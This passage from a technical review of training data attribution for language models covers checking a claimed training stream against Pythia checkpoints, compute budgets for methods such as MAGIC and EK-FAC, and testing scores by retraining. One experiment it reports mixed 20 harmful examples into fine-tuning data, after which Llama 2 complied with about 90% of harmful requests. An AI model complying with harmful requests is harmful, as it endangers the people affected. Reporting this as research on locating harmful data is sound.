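The same kinds of test can show whether a rebuilt stream is good enough for attribution. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed a set of them for auditors who want to check a developer's account of its training data. Their most direct test repeats a short stretch of training between two published checkpoints, $\theta_{i-1}$ and $\theta_i$. If the replay ends at $\hat\theta_i$, its error is

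$$e=\frac{\lVert\hat\theta_i-\theta_i\rVert}{\frac12\big(\lVert\hat\theta_i-\theta_{i-1}\rVert+\lVert\theta_i-\theta_{i-1}\rVert\big)}$$

Dividing by the average distance travelled makes the number easier to interpret. An exact replay gives 0, and two runs that move equally far in unrelated directions give about 1.41. The distances in the Pythia-2.8b-deduped tables are not divided this way, so it is hard to tell how large 2.36 is relative to the model's total movement.

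Besides the parameters, a replay needs the sequence numbers and the optimizer's state, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) lists among the things a developer should hand over for such a check. Repeating 1,000 of Pythia's steps takes 0.7% of the full run's computation. It is worth repeating the claimed stretch more than once to measure normal variation, and also running it with data known to be wrong.

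A less expensive test looks for text that the model has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure how much the loss on a training sequence $x$ falls between two checkpoints, compared with the average fall on text that was never in the training data:

$$\Delta(x)=\big[L(x;\theta_{i-1})-L(x;\theta_i)\big]-\big[\bar L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta_{i-1})-\bar L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta_i)\big]$$

Suppose the loss on the sequence falls from 2.60 to 2.54, while the average loss on unseen text falls from 2.62 to 2.60. The extra fall of 0.04 suggests that the model trained on the sequence during that interval. Losses on single sequences are noisy, so the test averages over many sequences. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, Choi and colleagues found that the advantage on a block of data was largest, on average, at the first checkpoint after training on it. With GPT-2, the pattern disappeared when they assigned the data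 to the wrong steps.

For Pythia, 1% of the data between two checkpoints is 10,240 sequences. The Pile's validation set can serve as the unseen text, because EleutherAI confirmed to Lesci and colleagues that it hadn't trained on that set. Choi and colleagues estimate that testing 1% of the data across a whole run adds about 1.3% to the training computation.

The same measurements can show whether part of the claimed data was missing from training. The test uses the value of $\Delta$ below which 10% of the unseen texts fall. If the model had trained on none of the claimed sequences, about 10% of them should fall below it too. If only 3% do, at most about 30% of the claimed sequences were absent. This limit is an estimate, and the true fraction may be much lower.

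The test can't detect text that the model saw but the claimed stream leaves out. Choi and colleagues secretly added 50% more text of the same kind to one interval, or 5% more in the form of GitHub code, and the average results barely changed, though replaying the interval did reveal the additions. A stream rebuilt from a copy of the Pile without Books3 could therefore pass the loss test for everything it still contains. The test also doesn't show the order of batches within an interval, and it becomes weaker late in training as the learning rate falls.

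The correlation test of Kuditipudi and colleagues covers the whole run with a single model and a reference, but the effects it measures are tiny. A p-value of $10^{-60}$ from 100,000 excerpts corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05. Some models they tested had correlations near 0.001, and it would take about 4 million excerpts for a correlation that small to reach twice its standard error. A study of word-for-word memorisation could easily miss such effects.

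A correlation can also be significant when part of the claimed order is wrong. If a random fifth of the steps were wrong, a correlation of 0.052 would fall to about 0.042, and the chance probability would still be around $10^{-39}$. Testing each tenth of the run separately would better show where the errors are. The excerpts are only 64 tokens long, so they provide little evidence about packing. The test also assumes that the developer shuffled the data at random, since otherwise a change in the kind of text could cause the correlation.

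As a further safeguard, Choi and colleagues propose that developers compute the random seed from hashes of all the data, so that changing a single bit gives a completely different training order. This sensitivity makes a lost stream hard to rebuild, but it also makes it hard to substitute a different dataset without someone noticing.

### Matching the claim to the record

Only some questions require exact replay. The method should depend on the best record available and the claim the researcher wants to make.

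| Record | Evidence that it is good enough | Suitable methods | What the scores can address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact stream | The tokens match the original files, the batch order comes from the run's own records, and a replay stays close to the checkpoints | SGD-influence, AdamW-influence, MAGIC | How this model would have changed if one sequence had been missing at its own step |
| Approximate stream | Loss tests place the sequences in the right intervals, but their batches are uncertain | TracIn at nearby checkpoints, SOURCE | Which texts or types of text mattered in different periods of training |
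| Corpus only | The documents match, but their order or packing is unknown | Influence functions, TRAK, TrackStar | Which texts the finished model's behaviour is most sensitive to |

The methods in the first row need a suitable starting state and the right code as well as an exact stream, and meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee that any score is accurate. With an approximate stream, a researcher might report that code data from the last third of training had the most influence on a query, but shouldn't name one batch as the cause. Repeating the analysis with several plausible orders is a useful check, because a conclusion that changes with the order depends on information the researcher doesn't have.

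With only the corpus, researchers can still train new models with and without certain documents. This can show how the documents affect models trained by the same recipe, but not what happened in the original run. Deduplication also limits how attribution scores can be interpreted. If the original data contained 50 copies of a page and the rebuilt corpus has one, removing that copy corresponds to removing all 50 from the original. A text's absence from the rebuilt corpus also isn't evidence that the original model never saw it.

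The standard stream is the better choice for a study that needs Pythia-2.8b-deduped, but it should count as approximate until someone confirms the batch order. If a study can use another model, the deduplicated 6.9B or 12B model is a better choice. Both showed a strong correlation with their claimed order, and neither has the same history of mislabelled files.

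## Choosing a method and budgeting the work

The surviving record of a training run determines which attribution methods are possible. Among those, the choice depends on how many queries there are and how much computation the researcher can afford. Quirke and colleagues provide a selection guide with their library, Bergson. They generally advise using the method closest to differentiating through the whole training run that time and hardware allow, which puts MAGIC first, SOURCE second and single-checkpoint methods last. They add four considerations:

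- MAGIC and SOURCE need intermediate checkpoints. For models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers release only the final parameters, these methods can explain only a fine-tuning run that the researcher carries out.
- Many queries favour EK-FAC or TrackStar, because one set of stored gradients can serve them all. TrackStar suits the largest corpora because it compresses the gradients first.
- MAGIC is worth its price when the exact ranking matters, or when the aim is to filter out dangerous knowledge very accurately.
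- Researchers who control the training can reduce the cost by training a small adapter instead of the whole model.

According to the Bergson documentation, running EK-FAC or TrackStar takes the equivalent of about one to two training runs, compared with three to five for MAGIC. The documented correlation with the results of retraining is above 0.9 for MAGIC "in well-behaved settings" and roughly 0.1 to 0.5 for EK-FAC and TrackStar.

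Most of the evidence for this advice comes from fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues measured accuracy on a fine-tuned GPT-2 and timed MAGIC on a fine-tuning run of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Pretraining is harder because MAGIC needs smooth training. Bergson's *MAGIC Attribution* adds larger batches, gradient clipping and tuned weight decay to the remedies described earlier, mostly to prevent spikes in the training loss. These too must be in place before training starts.

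According to Bergson's *Training*, the developers also haven't tried their trainer on models above 7 billion parameters. For very large pretraining runs, they suggest using GPT-NeoX for the forward phase and Bergson for the backward phase. Bergson would then have to reproduce the states that GPT-NeoX computed between checkpoints, but in the Pythia replays, even a change in gradient accumulation altered those states. For an existing pretrained model, a single-checkpoint score may therefore be more useful than a theoretically exact metagradient that is unstable in practice.

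### A budget for a 1.4-billion-parameter model

The following budget is arithmetic, not a measurement. It covers the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and its full stream of 146.4 million sequences, or about 300 billion tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so computing one gradient for every sequence takes

$$6\times(1.4\times10^9)\times(3.0\times10^{11})\approx2.5\times10^{21}\ \text{operations}$$

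Training the model once takes the same amount of computation. An A100 GPU that sustained 125 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its peak, would need 5,600 hours. Sixty-four of them would take three and a half days.

| Work | GPU-hours | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Score the stream at one checkpoint, on the fly | 5,600 | 0.6 GB of scores per query |
| Compute and store projected gradients (16,384 numbers each) | 5,600 | 4.8 TB |
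| Compute and store full gradients | 5,600 | 410 PB |
| Exact replay of the whole run, for one query | 17,000–28,000 | At least 6.4 TB |
| Exact replay of 100 steps, for one query | 12–20 | At least 170 GB |

The storage figures for gradients assume two bytes per number and a projection size of 16,384 numbers for the whole sequence. Quirke and colleagues instead kept 1,024 numbers per module in their TrackStar test. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model has 96 large weight matrices in its 24 layers, so that setting would produce 98,304 numbers per sequence and take up about 29 TB.

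Fitting the curvature takes additional computation and memory. EK-FAC uses two matrices for each weight matrix, and for this model they would contain about 4.6 billion numbers in total, nearly four times as many as the weights they describe. This memory requirement limits how large a model can be. On one machine with eight A100s, Quirke and colleagues completed plain gradient dot products on a model with 72 billion parameters, but the largest model they could handle with EK-FAC had 14 billion.

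Software efficiency matters too. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, report that their library processed 3.2 times as many sequences per second, on average, as the fastest of three competitors, which included Bergson. One reason is that it chooses between two exact ways to represent a layer's gradient. It can keep the full matrix, or the inputs and output gradients for each token, from which it can calculate the matrix. With $T$ tokens, $N_i$ inputs and $N_o$ outputs, the second form is smaller when

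$$T<\frac{N_iN_o}{N_i+N_o}$$

For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, the limit is 1,638 tokens, so the full matrix takes less space for Pythia's 2,048-token sequences. After projecting each side to 64 numbers, the limit is 32 tokens. The benchmark used only 512 sequences of 512 tokens per run, so the speed-up could be quite different over a whole pretraining stream.

### Storing gradients or scoring on the fly

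Scoring on the fly means computing each training gradient, comparing it with all the queries, saving the scores and discarding the gradient. This needs little storage and no compression, so the scores have no projection noise. Comparing two full gradients takes about two operations per parameter, while computing the gradient of a 2,048-token sequence takes over 12,000 per parameter, so a thousand queries would add only about 16% to the computation.

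Memory is a tighter limit, since each full query gradient takes 2.8 GB. Grosse and colleagues compressed their query gradients by approximating each layer's gradient with a rank-32 matrix, which would reduce each query to about 60 MB for this model.

Scoring on the fly requires the researcher to know all the queries in advance. Each later batch needs another pass over the stream, which takes 5,600 GPU-hours, whereas reading 4.8 TB of stored gradients at 3 GB per second takes 27 minutes. At assumed prices of \$2 per GPU-hour and \$20 per terabyte per month, a second pass costs about \$11,000 and storage costs about \$100 a month. Storing the gradients is therefore cheaper if a second batch of queries is likely, while scoring on the fly is better for a single planned study.

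Stored gradients are useful only for the checkpoint that produced them. According to Bergson's *Gradient Preprocessing*, the training and query gradients must have the same projection and the same optimizer correction, and the software has to apply that correction while it collects the gradients. A researcher who later wants a different correction has to collect the gradients again.

Larger projections improve accuracy but make each search slower. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) used LoGra to score 233,000 training examples for 1,000 queries. The search took 211 seconds, 96% of which was spent loading gradients. To reduce the loading time, they replaced each layer's projected gradient, a $d_1 \times d_2$ matrix, with the product of two vectors, which needs only $d_1+d_2$ numbers. The search then took 11 seconds, or 7 when they also compressed the curvature matrix.

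The compression loses some accuracy, but it makes room for a larger projection. Li and colleagues found in retraining tests on GPT-2 that using storage for larger projections improved accuracy more than storing extra vectors did. The 4.8 TB budget allows about 170 numbers per sequence for each of Pythia's 96 matrices. That is enough to store a 13 by 13 projection uncompressed, or two vectors that approximate an 85 by 85 projection. However, the largest collection Li and colleagues tested had 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, about a fortieth of the Pythia stream. Two vectors may also summarize a sequence poorly if it combines several unrelated documents.

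Developers who haven't yet trained their model can use less compute by saving the gradients during training. Bergson's *Gradient Collection* describes a tool that does this and can record the step for each training item. Quirke and colleagues estimate that it makes training 17% slower. Here, that would add about 950 GPU-hours, compared with 5,600 for a separate pass, and each gradient would be computed with the parameters the model had when it trained on that sequence. The query gradients would still have to come from saved checkpoints.

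### The price of exact replay

For this model, one full optimizer state takes about 17 GB, so all 143,000 states would fill 2.4 petabytes. Bergson offers two ways to store fewer. For a run of $N$ steps, Engstrom and colleagues' REPLAY needs storage that grows with $\log N$ and computation that grows with $N\log N$. With Bergson's own scheme, storage grows faster, with $\sqrt N$, but computation grows only with $N$.

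For the full Pythia run, the square root of the number of steps is about 378, so the second scheme saves one state every 378 steps. It then works backwards from the last saved state, one segment at a time, rerunning each segment with every state kept and then differentiating through it. The figures in the table come straight from the scaling formulas, so the real numbers may differ by a small factor. They also count the differentiation as one run, although it takes longer than ordinary training.

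| Scheme | States held | Space | Runs through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLAY, 2 segments per level | 34 | 0.6 TB | 18 |
| REPLAY, 10 segments per level | 52 | 0.9 TB | 6 |
| Square root | 378 on disk and up to 378 in memory | 6.4 TB each | 3 |

The estimate of three to five training runs seems to assume plenty of storage, since a researcher with only 0.6 TB would need about 18 for a single query.

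Bergson's sources disagree about how much computation the square-root scheme needs. Quirke and colleagues give it as proportional to $N$, but "MAGIC Attribution" gives $N\sqrt N$ for the default setting. The higher figure would make sense if the software returned to the last saved state for every step instead of keeping the segment in memory. That would add an average of about 189 steps for each step of training, or 27 million in total, which is impractical. Timing two short runs first, one of 400 steps and one of 1,600, would help show which figure applies. The longer run should take about four times as long if the computation is proportional to $N$, and eight times as long if it is proportional to $N\sqrt N$.

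A short window needs far less compute and storage. Over 100 steps, the square-root scheme stores about 10 states, or 170 GB, and the replay scores 102,400 sequences. The scores measure each sequence's effect on the model at the end of the window, which may be very different from its effect on the finished model. Following a sequence from step 50,000 to the end would require replaying 93,000 steps, or 65% of the run.

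### Matching the method to the study

With these costs, the choice for a few common situations is fairly clear.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| A few planned queries, one checkpoint and the text | EK-FAC, scored on the fly with full gradients |
| Many queries that will arrive over several months | TrackStar with stored gradients |
| Checkpoints from the whole run, and the approximate step of each sequence | TracIn, with each sequence scored at the checkpoint nearest its own step |
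| A sudden change in behaviour within a short, known stretch of training | MAGIC over that stretch, given exact batches and a full starting state |
| A fine-tuning run that the researcher controls | MAGIC over the whole run |

The third option still takes only one gradient pass, because it scores each sequence at one checkpoint. The researcher needs a query gradient at every checkpoint, but these take almost no compute compared with the training gradients.

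The advice to choose the most exact method is easiest to follow for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same model on 10,000 examples of 512 tokens takes about six minutes on one GPU at the assumed speed. Even if MAGIC took five times as long, it would need half an hour per query, or about two days for 100 queries.

### Economies and what they can hide

Sampling is the simplest way to reduce the computation. Scoring a random 1% of the stream takes 56 GPU-hours and works well for comparing broad sources, such as code and encyclopaedia articles, but badly for rare text. If 20 sequences in the stream contain a fact, a 1% sample has only an 18% chance of including any of them, compared with 88% for a 10% sample. The highest-scoring sequence in a 1% sample will, on average, rank around 100th in the full stream, so researchers shouldn't present it as the main source of a behaviour.

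Pre-filtering by text search keeps rare passages that share words with the query, but it can miss influential passages that don't, as Grosse and colleagues found with their keyword filter. Scoring a random sample as well can show how much the filter missed. Suppose a researcher scores 10,000 sequences chosen by BM25 and 100,000 chosen at random, which takes about four GPU-hours. If three of the random sequences score higher than the tenth-best filtered one, the whole stream probably contains about 4,400 such sequences. An estimate based on three sequences is rough, but it would be enough to show that the filtered ranking is seriously incomplete.

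Adapters reduce storage much more than computation. For the layer with 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, a rank-16 LoRA adapter has 164,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Each gradient still has to pass through the full model, so skipping the gradients for the original weights saves at most about a third of the operations. If the researcher fine-tuned the model through that adapter, the adapter's gradients cover everything fine-tuning changed, but they don't cover pretraining, which changed all the weights. Collecting gradients from a new adapter attached to a pretrained model amounts to another random projection, with the usual noise.

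Scoring with a smaller proxy model takes less computation, roughly in proportion to the model's size. Pythia is convenient because its smaller models were trained on the same data as the larger ones. Scoring the stream with the 160-million-parameter model would take about a ninth of the computation. However, a proxy can't explain a behaviour it doesn't have. On Chang and colleagues' factual questions, their 154-million-parameter model answered 16.3% correctly and their 8-billion-parameter model 32.4%, so the smaller one must have missed at least about half of the questions that the larger one got right. Even when both models give the same answer, they may have learned it from different text. Before relying on a proxy, a researcher should score a sample with both models and compare the rankings, especially near the top.

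Current tools can't fully score some models. According to its *Limitations*, the Bergson library doesn't attribute the expert layers in some recent mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. Since these blocks usually hold most of the parameters, the scores could miss much of what the model learned.

Low precision saves time and memory, but Quirke and colleagues say its effect on accuracy is not well understood. The 16-bit format bfloat16 can't represent any number between 1 and about 1.008, so small differences between two similar gradients can disappear. Bergson's *Numerical Stability* describes another problem. In some models, a sequence's gradient depends on what else is in its batch. Bergson includes a test that finds the least resource-intensive setting that avoids this.

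The page also lists how long it took to collect gradients for 500 documents on one A100. OLMo-2-1B, a model of about a billion parameters, took 45.5 seconds in bfloat16, 51.3 seconds in a mixed format called TF32 and 131.8 seconds in full 32-bit precision. The much smaller Pythia-160M took 31.2 seconds in bfloat16, so start-up probably accounts for much of the total. These times are therefore no basis for estimating a long run, and full precision may slow a whole stream by more than the threefold difference measured here.

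## Testing scores against retraining

The most direct test of attribution scores is to change the training data, retrain the model and check whether its behaviour on the query changes as predicted. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) summarises many such tests in one number, which is only as reliable as the retraining used to compute it.

### The procedure

1. Choose what fraction of the training sequences to remove, often 1%, and draw random subsets of that size. Save the list of sequences in each subset.
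2. Add up the scores in each subset to get the predicted change in the query.
3. Restore the original starting point, including the parameters, the optimizer's averages, the data order and every other random choice.
4. Train again with one subset removed, and repeat for every subset.
5. Measure each query after each run and subtract its value after the original run.
6. For each query, compute the rank correlation between the predicted and observed changes. Report the average over queries and the spread.

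Bergson, the library by Quirke and colleagues, removes a sequence by multiplying its loss by zero, which keeps every other sequence in its original batch. Deleting the sequence from the data file would move a later one into its place and change every batch that follows. The software should also keep dividing the summed loss by the original batch size. Otherwise the remaining sequences in that batch gain a little weight, which the scores don't predict.

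Signs need care. If $\beta_i$ is the metagradient for sequence $i$, the predicted effect of removing a subset $R$ is

$$F(w^{-R})-F(w)\approx-\sum_{i\in R}\beta_i$$

A lost minus sign turns an LDS of 0.9 into −0.9. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, a study of MAGIC on small language models, checked for a related mistake, matching scores to the wrong sequences. They redrew their subsets from the saved seed, summed the stored scores again and compared the sums with those from the original test. All the sums matched, so the scores belonged to the right sequences.

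The retrained models don't depend on the attribution method, so the same set can test any number of methods. A simple method, such as the dot product of gradients at one checkpoint, is worth including to see whether a method that needs more computation does better.

### How many subsets and queries

When the true correlation is close to zero, an estimate from $m$ retrained models has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{m-1}$.

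| Retrained models | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30 |
| 48 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.05 |

A method with a true LDS of 0.2 is therefore hard to tell from chance with 48 models but easy with 400. Fewer models are enough to estimate a high score precisely. With 48, an estimate of 0.99 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.98 to 0.99.

More queries don't make up for too few retrained models, because all the queries are measured on the same models and their errors may be correlated. Testing several queries is still necessary, since a method can do well on one and badly on another. Quirke and colleagues used 50 queries, while Lee and colleagues used eight for each of their main tests.

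Quirke and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by bootstrap: they repeatedly drew 400 models at random from the 400 they had, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the score each time. These intervals cover the uncertainty from having a limited number of retrained models, but not the uncertainty from the choice of queries or of the original training run. Drawing the queries at random as well would cover the uncertainty from the choice of queries, but only more training runs can cover the uncertainty from the original run.

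If the effects of single sequences add up, the spread of effects between random subsets grows with the square root of subset size. Subsets of 256 sequences therefore produce a spread 16 times as large as single sequences do, which makes the effects easier to see above any noise. But subsets can also be too large, because the straight-line prediction holds only for small changes to the data.

### Noise between training runs

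If the retrained models differ in their random seeds as well as in their data, even perfect scores will get a low correlation. Let $S$ be the variance in the query caused by removing different subsets, and $N$ the variance caused by chance. If the experimenter averages $r$ runs per subset, the highest correlation that any method can expect is

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{S}{S+N/r}}$$

When $S$ and $N$ are equal, this ceiling is 0.71 for one run per subset and 0.89 for four. When $N$ is 100 times $S$, which can easily happen if each subset contains a single sequence, the ceiling for one run is 0.10.

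Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise on small image classifiers. Their first dataset had 150 handwritten digits for training and 900 for testing, which made 135,000 training-test pairs. For each training image, they trained ten models with it and ten without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each. They used a t-test to see whether removing the image changed the loss on a test image by more than chance would explain.

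When the models shared their initial parameters and differed only in their batches, the average p-value was 0.025. When the initial parameters differed, it rose to 0.331, and on a second dataset, CIFAR-10, it was 0.692. A larger network averaged 0.786 on the digits even with shared initial parameters. A well-calibrated test on pure noise should average 0.5, so the test is probably flawed and the exact values deserve little weight, but the contrast between the settings is still clear.

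Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between average scores and the average effect of retraining for any of the gradient methods they examined in detail. Cosine similarity between gradients was far more consistent from run to run than the true effects were, so agreement between seeds isn't evidence that a method is accurate. They did find some pairs with a reliable effect in most of their experiments, and they recommend trusting attribution only for those pairs.

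Their datasets had a few hundred images. One sequence among Pythia's 146 million will usually have a much smaller effect, so removing single sequences and retraining with new seeds is a poor way to judge attribution. Removing one sequence can still work if the experimenter fixes every random choice, as Deng and colleagues did when they tested AdamW-influence, but this measures the effect on one particular model. To measure the average effect across models trained with different seeds, the experimenter has to remove larger groups of sequences and repeat each removal with several seeds.

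### The early warnings, and a dispute about the test

In 2017, Koh and Liang showed good agreement between influence functions and retraining on a neural network with only 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this held for other networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough to compute the exact curvature matrix. The rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the network's hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Using an approximate inverse of the curvature matrix instead of the exact inverse made only a small difference, so most of the error came from the influence formula itself.

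Basu and colleagues then tested larger image classifiers. The table lists these from shallowest to deepest and gives the rank correlation for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

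Among networks trained with weight decay, the deeper ones did worse, but weight decay helped some networks and hurt others. Each figure comes from one test image and 40 training images, so a difference of 0.2 may be due to chance. The correlation also varied widely between test images, from 0.38 to 0.92 for a small network trained on a tenth of MNIST. It was also much lower for training images with ordinary scores than for those with the highest scores.

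Basu and colleagues' experiment on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, shows how retraining can fail as a standard for testing scores. They removed one image at a time and continued training from the finished model for two more passes through the data. The correlations with influence scores were all below 0.15. But when they continued training without removing anything, the loss on one test image still changed by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one image. They suggested removing groups of images instead.

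*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. They blame the earlier result on a lack of repetition. But their experiment wasn't an exact copy, because they computed influence and retrained using only the last layer of each network. On the larger image datasets, they agreed with Basu and colleagues that the correlation falls sharply in bigger networks.

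Epifano and colleagues' more lasting criticism is of the validation procedure. To save time, they had continued training from the finished model, as Basu and colleagues had. On Iris, the test loss settled smoothly during this extra training, but on MNIST it fluctuated, as if the model had left the minimum that the influence formula assumes. Basu and colleagues had found that this shortcut gave similar results to training from scratch, but Epifano and colleagues doubt that this holds for large models and datasets. Experiments by Bae and colleagues in 2022 already supported this doubt, because the two kinds of retraining produced very different correlations for the same networks.

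Epifano and colleagues also object to rank correlation, because they found two cases with the same value of 0.85, one where the estimates fitted the true changes well and one where they fitted badly. Part of the problem is that they took the absolute value, which counts a completely reversed ranking as a success. Ranks also ignore the size of the effects. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation and a plot of predicted against observed changes help because they take size into account.

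### Do the methods work on language models?

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues tested three influence methods that need little compute on two 7-billion-parameter chat models. In one experiment, they mixed 20 harmful examples into 230 harmless ones and fine-tuned the models on the mixture. Llama 2 then complied with about 90% of harmful requests, compared with less than 1% after fine-tuning on only harmless examples. The harmful examples as a group had clearly caused the change, so a good method should rank them highly.

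For Llama 2, the methods ranked a harmful example first in 0.1%, 0.3% and 7.3% of cases, while choosing at random would succeed in 8%. For Mistral, they succeeded in 10% to 21% of cases. Comparing the model's internal activations on the training example and the response, which uses no gradients, succeeded in at least 96% of cases for both models. It was worse at finding the rest of the harmful examples, and for Mistral only 16% of the 20 examples it ranked highest were harmful.

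Li and colleagues blame the failure of the methods they tried on errors in the inverse curvature, uncertain convergence and the use of parameter changes as a guide to behaviour. They didn't try EK-FAC or MAGIC. They also never removed the 20 harmful examples one by one or in small groups, so their experiment can't show which examples mattered most. Activation similarity could be very good at finding harmful text without predicting the effect of removing any particular example.

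Results like these depend heavily on the task. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests three uses of attribution: choosing training data, finding toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best on all three, and simpler alternatives such as text classifiers sometimes matched or beat attribution. Small changes to a test could also change the results greatly. When Jiao and colleagues added safe refusals that resembled the unsafe examples in style, the attribution methods became much worse at finding the unsafe ones, so they may have been detecting style or topic more than harm.

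Quirke and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment from June 2026 tests the predictions directly. Two of its results appeared earlier. The fine-tuning data was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives averages over the 50 queries, with 95% confidence intervals from the 400 retrained models.

| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 ± 0.005 | 0.979 ± 0.006 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 ± 0.039 | 0.431 ± 0.048 |
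| EK-FAC | 0.257 ± 0.015 | 0.295 ± 0.016 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.015 |

MAGIC's Pearson correlation of 0.979 means that its predictions account for about 96% of the variance in the retrained models' losses, so noise can account for at most about 4%. The other methods' low scores therefore come from errors in their predictions of this run. SOURCE accounts for about 19% of the variance, EK-FAC for 9% and TrackStar for 4%.

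A method with a low LDS can still be useful. Random subsets consist mostly of sequences with ordinary scores, so the LDS is a poor test of the few highest scores, which often belong to the sequences a researcher wants to read. TrackStar also scales its gradients to find relevant text, which changes what its scores measure. But in a setting like this one, single-checkpoint scores will probably be little help in predicting the effect of removing part of the data.

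### MAGIC on models trained from scratch

Lee and colleagues tested whether MAGIC stays this accurate while a model is learning a new ability from scratch. They trained language models of 86 million and 152 million parameters on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic, in sequences of 512 tokens. The arithmetic came in four families: worked examples, descriptions in words, code, and single operations such as 88 × 2 = 176, which they call primitive facts. The training data included multiplication followed by addition but never the reverse, and they tested the models on 200 problems in the missing order. The larger model learned to solve all 200 and the smaller one 189. The query was the loss on the correct answers.

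MAGIC failed on the smaller model's whole run of 30,518 steps. As the calculation moved backwards through training, the metagradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.45%, it doubles about every 154 steps and passes the largest number 32-bit arithmetic can hold after about 20,000 steps. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite. The largest finite score was $5.5\times10^{30}$, which would mean removing one sequence changes the loss by that amount. A wider number format would avoid the overflow but wouldn't make such a prediction more believable.

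Lee and colleagues then limited the size of the metagradient during the backward calculation, which leaves the trained model unchanged. This made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 for one training run and 0.168 for another. Each time the limit applies, it shrinks the scores of all earlier sequences relative to those of later ones, so adding up scores from different parts of the run no longer gives the derivative.

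Each of these two results comes from only 12 retrained models. A correlation of 0.217 from 12 models has a 95% interval of about −0.41 to 0.70, so the experiment rules out near-perfect accuracy but not moderate accuracy. More damping in the optimizer didn't solve the problem either, because the two stronger settings that Lee and colleagues tried stopped the model from learning any arithmetic.

#### Short windows

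MAGIC did much better over short stretches of training. Starting from four checkpoints of the larger model, Lee and colleagues trained for 100 more steps on 25,600 new sequences, using each sequence twice. They scored only those 100 steps and tested the scores with 48 retrained models and eight queries.

| Stage of learning | Problems solved at the start | Median LDS | Range over queries |
|---|---|---|---|
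| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

The dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint reached an LDS of only 0.13 and 0.21 in the two of these windows where it was tested. Its ranking still looked sensible, with arithmetic among the helpful sequences and web text among the harmful ones, so scores need to be tested against retraining even when the ranking looks plausible.

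Tests on the smaller model show how quickly the accuracy can disappear.

| Sequences per step | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |

With 64 sequences per step, the LDS was 0.08. Smaller batches mean more steps for the same amount of data, and Lee and colleagues say their tests can't separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps. If the 64-sequence test used as much data as the 512-sequence one, it ran for 200 steps, which may explain the low LDS.

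The windows were new continuations with 512 sequences per step, not replays of the original run, which used 64. Anyone studying how the original model learned arithmetic would have to replay its own batches of 64, and the only reported test at that size failed. The windows also used a constant learning rate, so they don't show whether longer windows would work near the end of pretraining, when the rate is usually much lower.

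#### Rankings that change and patterns that remain

High accuracy within one run didn't carry over to others. Lee and colleagues scored the same sequences in four windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping. Rank correlations between the windows ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Changing the random seed gave correlations from 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of sequences in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

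These figures also suggest how many runs a study of the typical run would need to average. Suppose each score is the sum of a part common to all runs and a part specific to one run. A correlation of 0.09 means the common part makes up 9% of the variance. The scores from one run would then correlate at 0.30 with the common part, and the average over ten runs would correlate at about 0.70. Most of the measured correlations were below 0.09, so ten runs might well be too few.

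Patterns for whole families of data were more stable. In the window before the skill appeared, worked examples were 2.8 times as common among the most helpful 5% of sequences as in the training data overall, and 2.6 times as common among the most harmful 5%. Primitive facts were about 2.1 times as common in both groups, and web text was rare in both. Runs with other seeds, batch sizes and optimizers showed similar patterns.

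Lee and colleagues tested which families the model needed by removing 3,200 of the 25,600 sequences, enough to cover a whole arithmetic family or a quarter of the web text. They then trained for eight passes over the rest, starting from the checkpoint where the skill was appearing. The results are averages over three seeds.

| Data removed | How over-represented it was among the most helpful 5% | Problems solved, of 200 |
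|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 126 |
| Code | 1.39 | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 1.21 | 143.7 |
| Random sequences | – | 148 |
| Part of the web text | 0.16 | 163 |

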